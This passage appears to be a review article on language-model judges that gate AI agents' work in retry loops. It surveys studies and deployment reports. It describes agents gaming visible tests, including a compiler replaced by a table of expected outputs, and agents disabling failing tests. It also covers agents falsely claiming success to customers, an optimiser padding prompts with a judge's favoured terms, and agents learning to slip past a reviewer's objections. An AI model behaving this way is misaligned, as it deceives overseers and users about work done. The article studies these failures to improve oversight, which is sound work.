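| Simulator | 0% | 0% | 113 | 113 |

One run under the first gate shows how the losses arose. The agent removed two steps, wrote a clearer headline and button, and dropped a verification step. These changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email box on the landing page and a named testimonial. All three additions are standard marketing advice, but each lowered the count, which ended at 91.

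The stronger model made similar mistakes. It approved a restyled opening section as clean and easy to use, and sign-ups fell by 23. The files available to it showed that the page had grown, but not how strongly these visitors reacted to page size.

The judge's percentages come from only 18 edits. It accepted 5 of the 8 improvements and 4 of the 10 useless or harmful edits. A judge that picked nine of the 18 at random would do at least that well about a third of the time, so the experiment cannot show whether the stronger model had any skill at this task.

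### What was measured and what follows by definition

The simulator's perfect record follows from its acceptance rule, so it is not a finding. A gate that accepts an edit only when sign-ups rise cannot accept one that lowers them, and the page it keeps never falls below its best count. The simulator also supplied the scores in the table, so the count was not a held-out check for this gate. The first gate's record follows almost as directly from the agent's claims. The agent always claimed an improvement, so the gate accepted every edit, and its wrong approvals only show how often the agent made a bad one. The experiment did measure the agent's claims, the stronger model's errors and the sign-up counts that each loop reached.

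Some of the stronger model's errors are also debatable. It rejected the removal of an email verification step because this would let in unverified sign-ups. The simulator counted the removal as a gain of 7 because it did not distinguish real addresses from fake ones. The model also rejected rewrites that gained 15 and 16 sign-ups because it suspected they had broken links, but whether links work is not one of the simulator's four properties. An agent can't use persuasion to get a bad edit past an outside measurement, but it can still game one that measures the wrong thing.

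The simulator gate may also have helped by telling the agent the sign-up count as well as the verdict. In three further runs, Park and Choi returned only the verdict. The final count averaged 110 instead of 113, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the decisions about which edits to keep. But single runs ended anywhere from 92 to 130, so three runs per version could easily miss a moderate effect.

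### When the requirements are in the files

Park and Choi also ran a task on which they expected the stronger model to succeed. The page had to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of copy. The stronger model's wrong approvals fell to zero. When the gate relied on the agent's own claim and never checked the files, half the edits that passed still met no additional requirement.

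Park and Choi conclude that the judge failed on the first task because of what it could see, not because of its quality. The result supports this, but the second task was also easier, since checking a list of five items takes much less skill than predicting how visitors will behave. The judge could read every file in both tasks, but in the first it lacked the rule connecting those files to sign-ups. A judge that had seen how earlier edits changed the number of sign-ups might have learned some of that rule, but Park and Choi did not try this.

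They have good reason to doubt that skill alone would be enough. They cite research on online experiments where, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas experts found plausible either didn't improve the measured result or made it worse. Companies run such experiments because experienced people can't reliably predict the outcome by looking at the page.

The size of the effect in a real market is unknown. The study used one agent, one stronger judge and three runs per condition, and its artificial visitors responded immediately and without noise. Real sign-ups fluctuate and arrive late, so a gate that accepts any edit followed by a rise in sign-ups would, by chance, keep some harmful edits and discard some good ones. The results also depend on the weights that Park and Choi gave the four properties. If praise from customers had attracted the visitors, the judge would have looked better.

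The idea for the experiment came from a consumer web service that had run an autonomous loop for six weeks. The loop judged its own work and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. Its rule was to accept a cycle that produced a new way of analysing the problem, so even an analysis of the stagnation counted as progress. When a separate evaluator began checking real outcomes, the agent turned from analysis to releasing changes. But the switch changed both the acceptance rule and the evaluator's access to evidence, and one deployment isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

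### A log that outweighs the video

The sign-up judge needed more evidence, but showing a judge less can also improve its verdicts. In Xu's video-repair experiment, the judge saw sixteen frames from each clip, which were enough to answer the question. It also saw the agent's execution log, which recorded the plan and the tools used.

Each clip was meant to show two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. Xu started with 36 clips in which the second event was missing. The judge checked each clip, and if it rejected one, the agent could generate a replacement, for up to four rounds. The log listed the plan and recorded that the video tool had finished successfully, which was true whether or not the woman drank. It contained no claim that anyone had seen her drink.

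| Judge | What it read | Failed clips accepted before any repair | Clips truly repaired at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames and log | 72% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames only | 14% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and log | 25% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and log, including the smaller judge's verdict | 69% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames only | 8% | 92% |

With the log, the smaller judge had passed all 36 clips by the end, although only 28% were truly repaired. The agent did nothing dishonest. Its language-model planner could have chosen a cheap action such as adding narration, but it generated a new clip each time the judge rejected one. The other 72% of clips had already passed, so the agent didn't remake them, and this limited how many it could repair. Removing the log tripled the average cost per clip, because the agent then had to remake the clips that failed.

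The plan and the tool's success message mostly didn't mislead the larger judge, but when Xu wrote the smaller judge's verdict into the log, the larger judge adopted many of the smaller one's mistakes. This matters because builders often use a less expensive judge during the work and a stronger one at the end.

Xu also kept the frames fixed and changed only the text, using 109 clips. Three open models accepted 7–19% of the clips in which the event was missing when they had no log, and 78–90% when a log reported success. This log included a line in which a checker confirmed the event, so the judges had more reason to trust it than the log in the repair loop. Telling them to use only the frames lowered the acceptance rate to 41–63%. On real videos that plainly showed a different action, a supportive log hardly changed the verdicts, so the danger is in clips that come close to showing the event.

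Commercial models did not have this weakness. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 12% of the failed clips without the log and 14% with it, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 were unaffected on smaller samples. GPT-5.4-mini was not clearly better than the open models at judging frames alone, so its advantage was in ignoring misleading evidence. Xu did not run these models in the repair loop, and the human labels for the clips were the author's own.

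Xu's remedy is to give the judge only the evidence that can settle each requirement. The judge would need the frames to check whether the woman drinks, and the log to check whether the agent made a plan before generating the clip. On four questions that called for the log, a judge that read only the log was right 89% to 100% of the time, about as often as one that also saw the frames. Shared history had a similar effect in the essay-editing loop, where the judge that didn't see it stayed closer to the human ratings.

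### Cheating in short programs, faults in long ones

Results from programming seem to conflict with Park and Choi's. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult contest problems and left the test files where the agents could read or edit them. A judge then read each problem and the final program to look for cheating, such as returning memorised answers to the tests. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes as the judge, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program. Hidden tests added little and missed three programs whose shortcuts happened to work on every test.

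Park and Choi point out that this fits their view, because in a short program the evidence of cheating is in the code, where a list of memorised answers is easy to recognise. But the evidence for the detection result is weaker than it first appears. The test of the judges included only 12 cases of cheating, and the rates Gabor and colleagues report for the two agents imply that only about four of those were on problems with clear requirements. People reviewed the programs that an automatic method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest.

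The judge also looked only for cheating, which is narrower than what a loop usually needs to check. On the clear problems, 35% of the programs that Claude Code wrote were honest but wrong, and a judge looking for cheating should pass those. The agents never saw the judge's verdicts, so they couldn't use them to search for a kind of cheating that it missed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much longer programs, with a test suite as the gate instead of a language model. The 30 tasks ranged from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates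 widened as tasks grew. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, although size was only a rough predictor.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler, which should translate any C program into machine instructions. The agent instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

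A judge that read the code would probably have recognised the table, for the same reason that judges caught memorised answers in *EvilGenie*, but nobody tested this. Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that joined tables and grouped results did not share the information they needed. A judge could have read all the code, but to find the fault it would have had to trace how thousands of lines interact. Running one query that combined the features would have exposed it. Gabor and colleagues also expect cheating to be harder to detect in large code bases, and they cite another study in which judges did much worse on real software projects than on contest problems.

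Longer searches did not reliably close the gap in *SpecBench*. In a related experiment in the same paper, agents repeatedly rewrote 43 GPU programs to make them faster. At 10 steps, the share of programs that ran faster in isolation was 26 percentage points higher than the share that also sped up a full training run. At 100 steps, the difference was 58 points. Gaming may not explain all of that difference, since speeding up a small part of a system may not noticeably speed up the whole.

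Showing the agents more of what the hidden tests measured had mixed results. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points. Even with the right feedback, an agent may be unable to write code that passes the tests.

### Evidence that judges overlook

Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that judges often don't do well even when they can see the deciding facts, so visibility isn't the whole explanation. The study examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent could change bookings, orders or accounts. When agents failed airline and retail tasks, they falsely claimed success in nearly half the cases. An agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database held no record of it.

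Five language-model judges read the conversations, including the agents' tool calls and their results. Advani measured how often each judge rated a randomly chosen false success as less complete than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the highest score for any judge with any instructions was 64%. That judge scored 63% when given the full task specification. Advani concludes that judges fail to use the information they already have.

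Confident closing claims seem to have raised the judges' ratings. Advani compared pairs of failed conversations in which one ended with a confident claim and the other with an honest admission of failure. The judges rated the confident one as more complete in 70% to 82% of pairs. Removing the agent's final message raised the best judge's score by only about six points, so the closing claim is only part of the problem.

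A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored 83% on new tasks. If a person had time to review only a tenth of the conversations, the tenth chosen by the classifier would include 72% of the false successes, and the tenth chosen by the best judge would include 13%. The text therefore contained useful clues, but the classifier had learned from conversations with known outcomes, and the judges had no such examples. When Advani trained the classifier on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored only 66% to 70%. It had evidently learned the typical wording of each business instead of checking whether the refund existed.

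Advani reports an even lower score of 54% for the best judge on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps. Both groups of runs in that comparison were failures, and they differed only in whether the agent admitted it. A perfect judge would have called every run incomplete and scored about 50%, so the 54% is not evidence of bad judging.

The five judges included older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer ones may be better at ignoring a confident tone, as the commercial models were with the video logs. Still, the study shows that access to the deciding evidence isn't enough. The judge also has to base its verdict on that evidence instead of on the agent's account.

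### Letting the judge look for itself

One way to meet both conditions is to let the judge use tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that query files, databases and running programs before they decide. In an example from *VeriCUA* (2026), a user asked an agent operating a device for one video. The agent recorded three clips and claimed to have finished, and two ordinary judges approved the run. A judge that read the device's media storage found the extra clips. Tool access can also prevent wrong rejections. In another case, both ordinary judges failed an agent that had queued items for playback in the right order, which only the app's database could confirm.

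Those are selected cases, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured the benefit over 516 agent runs in web research, databases and office software. They restored each database or desktop as the agent had left it and let the judge inspect it. On the F1 scale from 0 to 1, judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on average than judges that only read the record. Their average was still only 0.72, so a judge with access can look in the wrong place or misread what it finds.

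Agents may also make fewer false claims when someone else can check them. In Advani's data, false successes made up 3% of failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could inspect the state of the service, compared with 45% to 48% on airline and retail tasks. But telecom was a single type of task with 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in more than the customer's access.

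A record outside the conversation is useful only if the agent didn't write it. In AppWorld, agents reported their result by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, and they wrote "success" in 76% of the failed runs that Advani analysed. A judge would have found the failure in these runs by checking whether the payment or calendar entry existed, but looking up the reported result would only have shown it the agent's claim again.

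## Reports from systems in use

A report from a working system can show that a failure happens on ordinary tasks that nobody designed to provoke it. Readers can't estimate from such reports how often the failure happens, because builders write about the incidents they noticed, and a judge's wrong approvals are easy to miss. They can rarely identify the cause either, since a builder with a failing product tends to change several things at once.

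### Prompts that picked up the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes several months of running loops that improved agents' prompts (their standing instructions) for contract review, compliance review and code assessment, without changing any model's weights. A language model, the optimiser, rewrites an agent's prompt after seeing which test cases the agent failed. The scaffold then runs the agent again and keeps the new prompt unless the pass rate has dropped.

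In the compliance tasks, the agent had to explain why a contract clause broke a policy, and a judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to Wahi, the agent was no better at finding defects, and none of the earlier prompt changes had led the optimiser towards the judge's weighting.

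The size of the jump is uncertain. Each compliance suite had at most 19 test cases, and no suite that small could produce both percentages. The figures must either pool several suites or count different cases before and after. Wahi also gives no numbers for how well the agent found defects.

### Errors outside the judge

Another loop made an agent worse even though the judge followed its instructions. A program that converted human reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the comment described a violation. One contract lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported this, but the contract was labelled compliant, so the judge counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A more accurate judge would have relied on the same label and led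 to the same deletion.

An early optimisation loop tuned a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser was meant to bring the judge's ratings closer to reference scores, but one of its changes replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the faulty scaffold silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. These 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The scaffold selected the placeholder rubric as the best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

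The judge's ratings were often too generous. It gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained working passwords and discarded every error message, and it praised the library's error handling as defensive. A human expert would have to explain to such a judge why the code is dangerous. Wahi tried to do this through the rubric, with four rounds of changes that tightened the definitions, capped the score for known defects and added step-by-step checks. Exact agreement with the reference scores on 54 code directories fell from 46.3% with the original prompt to 42.6% after the four rounds.

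Wahi then kept the same rubric but made the judge write its reasons before its score. Agreement rose to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57. When the judge writes its score first, the reasons that follow can only justify that score.

The new order raised the number of exact matches from 23 directories to 28, three more than with the original prompt. Each version ran only once. Engineers had scored just 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them had scored the other 39. The final prompt matched the reference score on 80% of a 15-directory subset used for tuning. If that subset was part of the 54, the prompt matched on only about 41% of the rest. Asking for reasons first takes almost no extra effort and is probably worth doing, but the judge still disagreed with the reference score nearly half the time.

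### Checks that the reviewer cannot overrule

Wahi's main remedy was to take the final decision away from language models. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, the optimiser drafts a change to the prompt, and a third model reviews the draft. Every change goes through three steps:

1. Mechanical checks reject a change that adds more than one example, edits more than two instructions, tells the agent to use tools, or alters the required output format. The limit on edits rises to five when two existing rules conflict. The reviewer cannot overrule a rejection.
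2. The reviewer looks for faults that mechanical checks can't detect, such as a rule that fits only one test case.
3. The scaffold reruns the test cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

If a suite is large enough, the scaffold also sets aside some cases at the start. It hides them from the three models and checks only the overall pass rate on them for signs of overfitting. Wahi also plants cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. The idea came from a faulty answer key that required the agent to report a full stop in a contract's preamble as a serious violation. Some agents passed that case because they had access to stored answers.

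In about fifty rounds across ten suites, the safeguards intervened 13 times. In six cases the reviewer had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the scaffold restored the old prompt. Three more interventions involved changes that would have told an agent to read files or run commands, and one was an alarm set off by an impossible pass. The other three are less impressive. Two were rejections for adding too many examples, which the optimiser's own instructions had allowed. The third involved the placeholder rubric, but Wahi says elsewhere that a person caught it.

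These safeguards might not have stopped the preamble of favoured terms. The preamble raised the pass rate, so the third step would have kept it, and adding one instruction is within the limit on edits. The reviewer might have objected, but it is another language model with the usual weaknesses.

A frozen set of cases might not have helped either. On the largest suite, of 100 contract-editing cases, a new prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points (nine more passes) on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points (two more passes) on the 19 set aside. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim that the improvement generalises. But a language-model judge marked both groups, so a prompt tuned to the judge's vocabulary would have raised the pass rate on both. The Ladder has the same limit. Checking the 19 answers by hand would have revealed any such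 tuning.

Wahi wrote the account alone and built the system it describes. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases. Most had fewer than 20, which by Wahi's own rule is too few to set any aside. All the models came from one family, and outsiders can't inspect the system. The account is good evidence that these failures occur in commercial work, but much weaker evidence for the remedies, because it includes no comparison runs without them.

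### An optimiser that remembers its rejections

When the reviewer rejects a change, the scaffold returns the objections to the optimiser and allows up to three retries. If they all fail, it abandons the round. The optimiser stays in the same conversation, so it can see its earlier drafts and every objection to them, while the reviewer keeps no memory.

Suppose the optimiser drafts a rule by copying a sentence from one failed contract. The reviewer rejects the draft because of the copied sentence, so the optimiser rephrases it. The reviewer then rejects the new draft because it names a company, so the optimiser replaces the name with "the supplier". The next draft passes, although the rule may still be right only for that one contract. The rejections gave the optimiser information about which signs of a bad rule this reviewer detects, and removing those signs was easier than finding a better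 rule.

Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at satisfying the reviewer. The cap limits how many objections the optimiser can collect, but it doesn't show which has happened. A scaffold could start the optimiser afresh for each attempt, but the optimiser could then repeat ideas that the reviewer has already rejected. Rerunning the test cases helps if the narrow rule does harm on other contracts, but not if the rule merely encodes one answer.

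### Judges in agent products

Developers of several agent products have described the judges they use. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running agents, has an outcomes feature, in which a judge checks the agent's finished work against the user's rubric. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents the feature, and Nowicki and Bhat's *Outcomes* (2026) gives a worked example. Spotify uses a coding agent called Honk to make routine changes across thousands of software components. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes Honk's judge, and Tech Trenches, an engineering blog, gives the retry limit. The table compares these systems with Claude Code's goal mode and Anthropic's scaffold for building web pages and applications.

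| System | What the judge can see | Limit on attempts | What developers report about its strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents outcomes | The rubric and the finished work, with the same tools as the agent | 3 rounds by default, 20 at most | Tends to approve everything unless the rubric demands evidence |
| Claude Code goal mode | The goal and the conversation | None, unless the user writes one into the goal | No figures; the advice is to choose goals that the agent's output can demonstrate |
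| Anthropic's web scaffold | The page or application, running in a browser | 5 to 15 rounds for web pages | Excused real defects until an engineer had revised its instructions several times |
| Spotify's Honk | The code change and the original request | Three retries | Rejected about a quarter of sessions; accuracy not measured |

The two Anthropic products differ sharply in what they show their judges. The outcomes judge starts each round with a clean context and can't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent has no chance to persuade it. The goal-mode judge reads the whole conversation, including the agent's own account of what it has done, which makes it similar to the video judges that read a log alongside the frames.

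Goal mode also relies on the judge to enforce any retry limit. A user who wants a limit has to write something like "or stop after 20 turns" into the goal, and the same small model that determines whether the work is finished also determines whether the limit has been reached. Anthropic's program does stop the loop itself when the agent goes several turns without using a tool.

### A worked example of leniency

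Nowicki and Bhat warn that the judge's usual failure is to approve whatever it sees. If the rubric only requires a brief to cover electricity charges, the judge can pass any brief with a paragraph on the subject, without opening a source. They advise writing criteria that force the judge to produce evidence, such as a price per kilowatt. They also recommend erring on the strict side, since a judge that is too strict only adds another round. But false rejections also lower the quality of what the loop returns, as the retry calculations showed.

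In one example, an agent wrote a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The rubric required the net loss of a named charging company, cited to its annual or quarterly report, and a word-for-word quotation from each source to support the claim in the brief. The judge rejected the first draft because it cited a news article for the loss and left out the price of peak electricity. It rejected the second for citing a press release the company had filed with the regulator. In the third round it passed the brief, reporting that all six quotations matched their sources and supported their claims.

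But the quotation for the company's loss is only a table's title and column headings, without the loss or any other result. The rubric, which was written to show how to prevent leniency, required the judge to fail a quotation that didn't support its claim, so the third draft should have failed too. The source was now the right one, and the figure may well be correct, but the agent had fixed the fault the judge flagged and introduced another that the judge missed.

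Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the outcomes feature raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The gain for slide presentations was 10.1%. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic measured success. If Anthropic used a judge similar to the one in the outcomes feature, part of the gain could come from errors the two judges share.

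Users of such a loop can at least see how many attempts a pass took, because Managed Agents numbers each evaluation in its event log. It also records whether a run ended in approval or reached its limit. A builder could use these records to send late passes to a person.

The web-page scaffold's scores generally rose over the rounds before levelling off, but the engineer who built it regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The pages also became more complicated as the generator responded to criticism. The generator and the judge shared the same criteria, and a phrase in them about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look. Anthropic reports no ratings from other people, so the engineer's taste is the only evidence that the last page wasn't the best.

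### Spotify's judge, from useful to removed

Spotify runs its judge after mechanical checks confirm that the code builds and passes its tests. It added the judge because agents sometimes went beyond the request, for instance by reorganising code or switching off unreliable tests. Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter of them, and the agent corrected its work in about half of those. If the judge then passed all the corrected work, about one in seven of its approvals came after a rejection. At the time, Spotify had not tested the judge's accuracy, so nobody knew how many of those corrections were real repairs.

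The reported problem at Spotify was that the judge was too strict. Briefly's *QCon London 2026*, a summary of a talk by two Spotify engineers, reports that early agents disabled failing tests or moved to an older version of Java to make a build succeed. The judge was supposed to prevent this, but it also blocked valid changes. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, the judge raised the success rate from between 20% and 30% to about 80% in early versions, and Spotify removed it once the underlying models had improved. In the later system, the judge rejected only a quarter of sessions, so it could have improved at most a quarter of the results and can't have produced a gain as large as the early one.

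A judge can become a burden in this way even if its error rates stay the same, because the generator improves. The hypothetical judge from the retry calculations rejects 66.4% of wrong outputs and 16.2% of right ones. If the generator is right 25% of the time, the judge rejects a wrong output in 50% of sessions and a right one in 4%. Once the generator is right 95% of the time, those figures become about 3% and 15%.

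Anthropic's engineer similarly found that, with a stronger generator, the web scaffold's judge was unnecessary for tasks the generator could reliably do alone, but still found missing features in more ambitious applications. Spotify kept its mechanical checks. Its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes an agent that runs builds on several operating systems and corrects its work when an automatic style checker flags a problem.

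### The generator's readiness to cheat

Generators differ in how readily they take dishonest shortcuts. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models across 25 scenarios, counting cases in which an agent exploited a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%.

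Gray Swan's rates suggest that the choice of generator could matter a great deal in a retry loop, although they don't measure such loops or show how a model behaves after a judge has rejected its work several times. Suppose, for illustration, that each rate applies to every attempt, and that the judge accepts half of all dishonest outputs but accepts honest outputs only when they are correct. The table gives the share of accepted outputs that would be dishonest.

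| Cheating rate per attempt | Easy task (80% of honest attempts accepted) | Hard task (1% of honest attempts accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 4.1% | 3% | 68% |
| 62.8% | 51% | 99% |

Dishonest passes, like ordinary wrong approvals, make up a larger share of passes on the hard task because nearly all honest attempts fail. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan on a similar concern, that agents get many chances to cheat each day, so even a low rate of cheating adds up.

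A model's cheating rate also depends on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, nearly three times its figure from Gray Swan, and Grok had the highest at 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. Such an instruction would not have prevented the preamble in Wahi's compliance loop, because the agent followed its prompt and the optimiser broke no rule.
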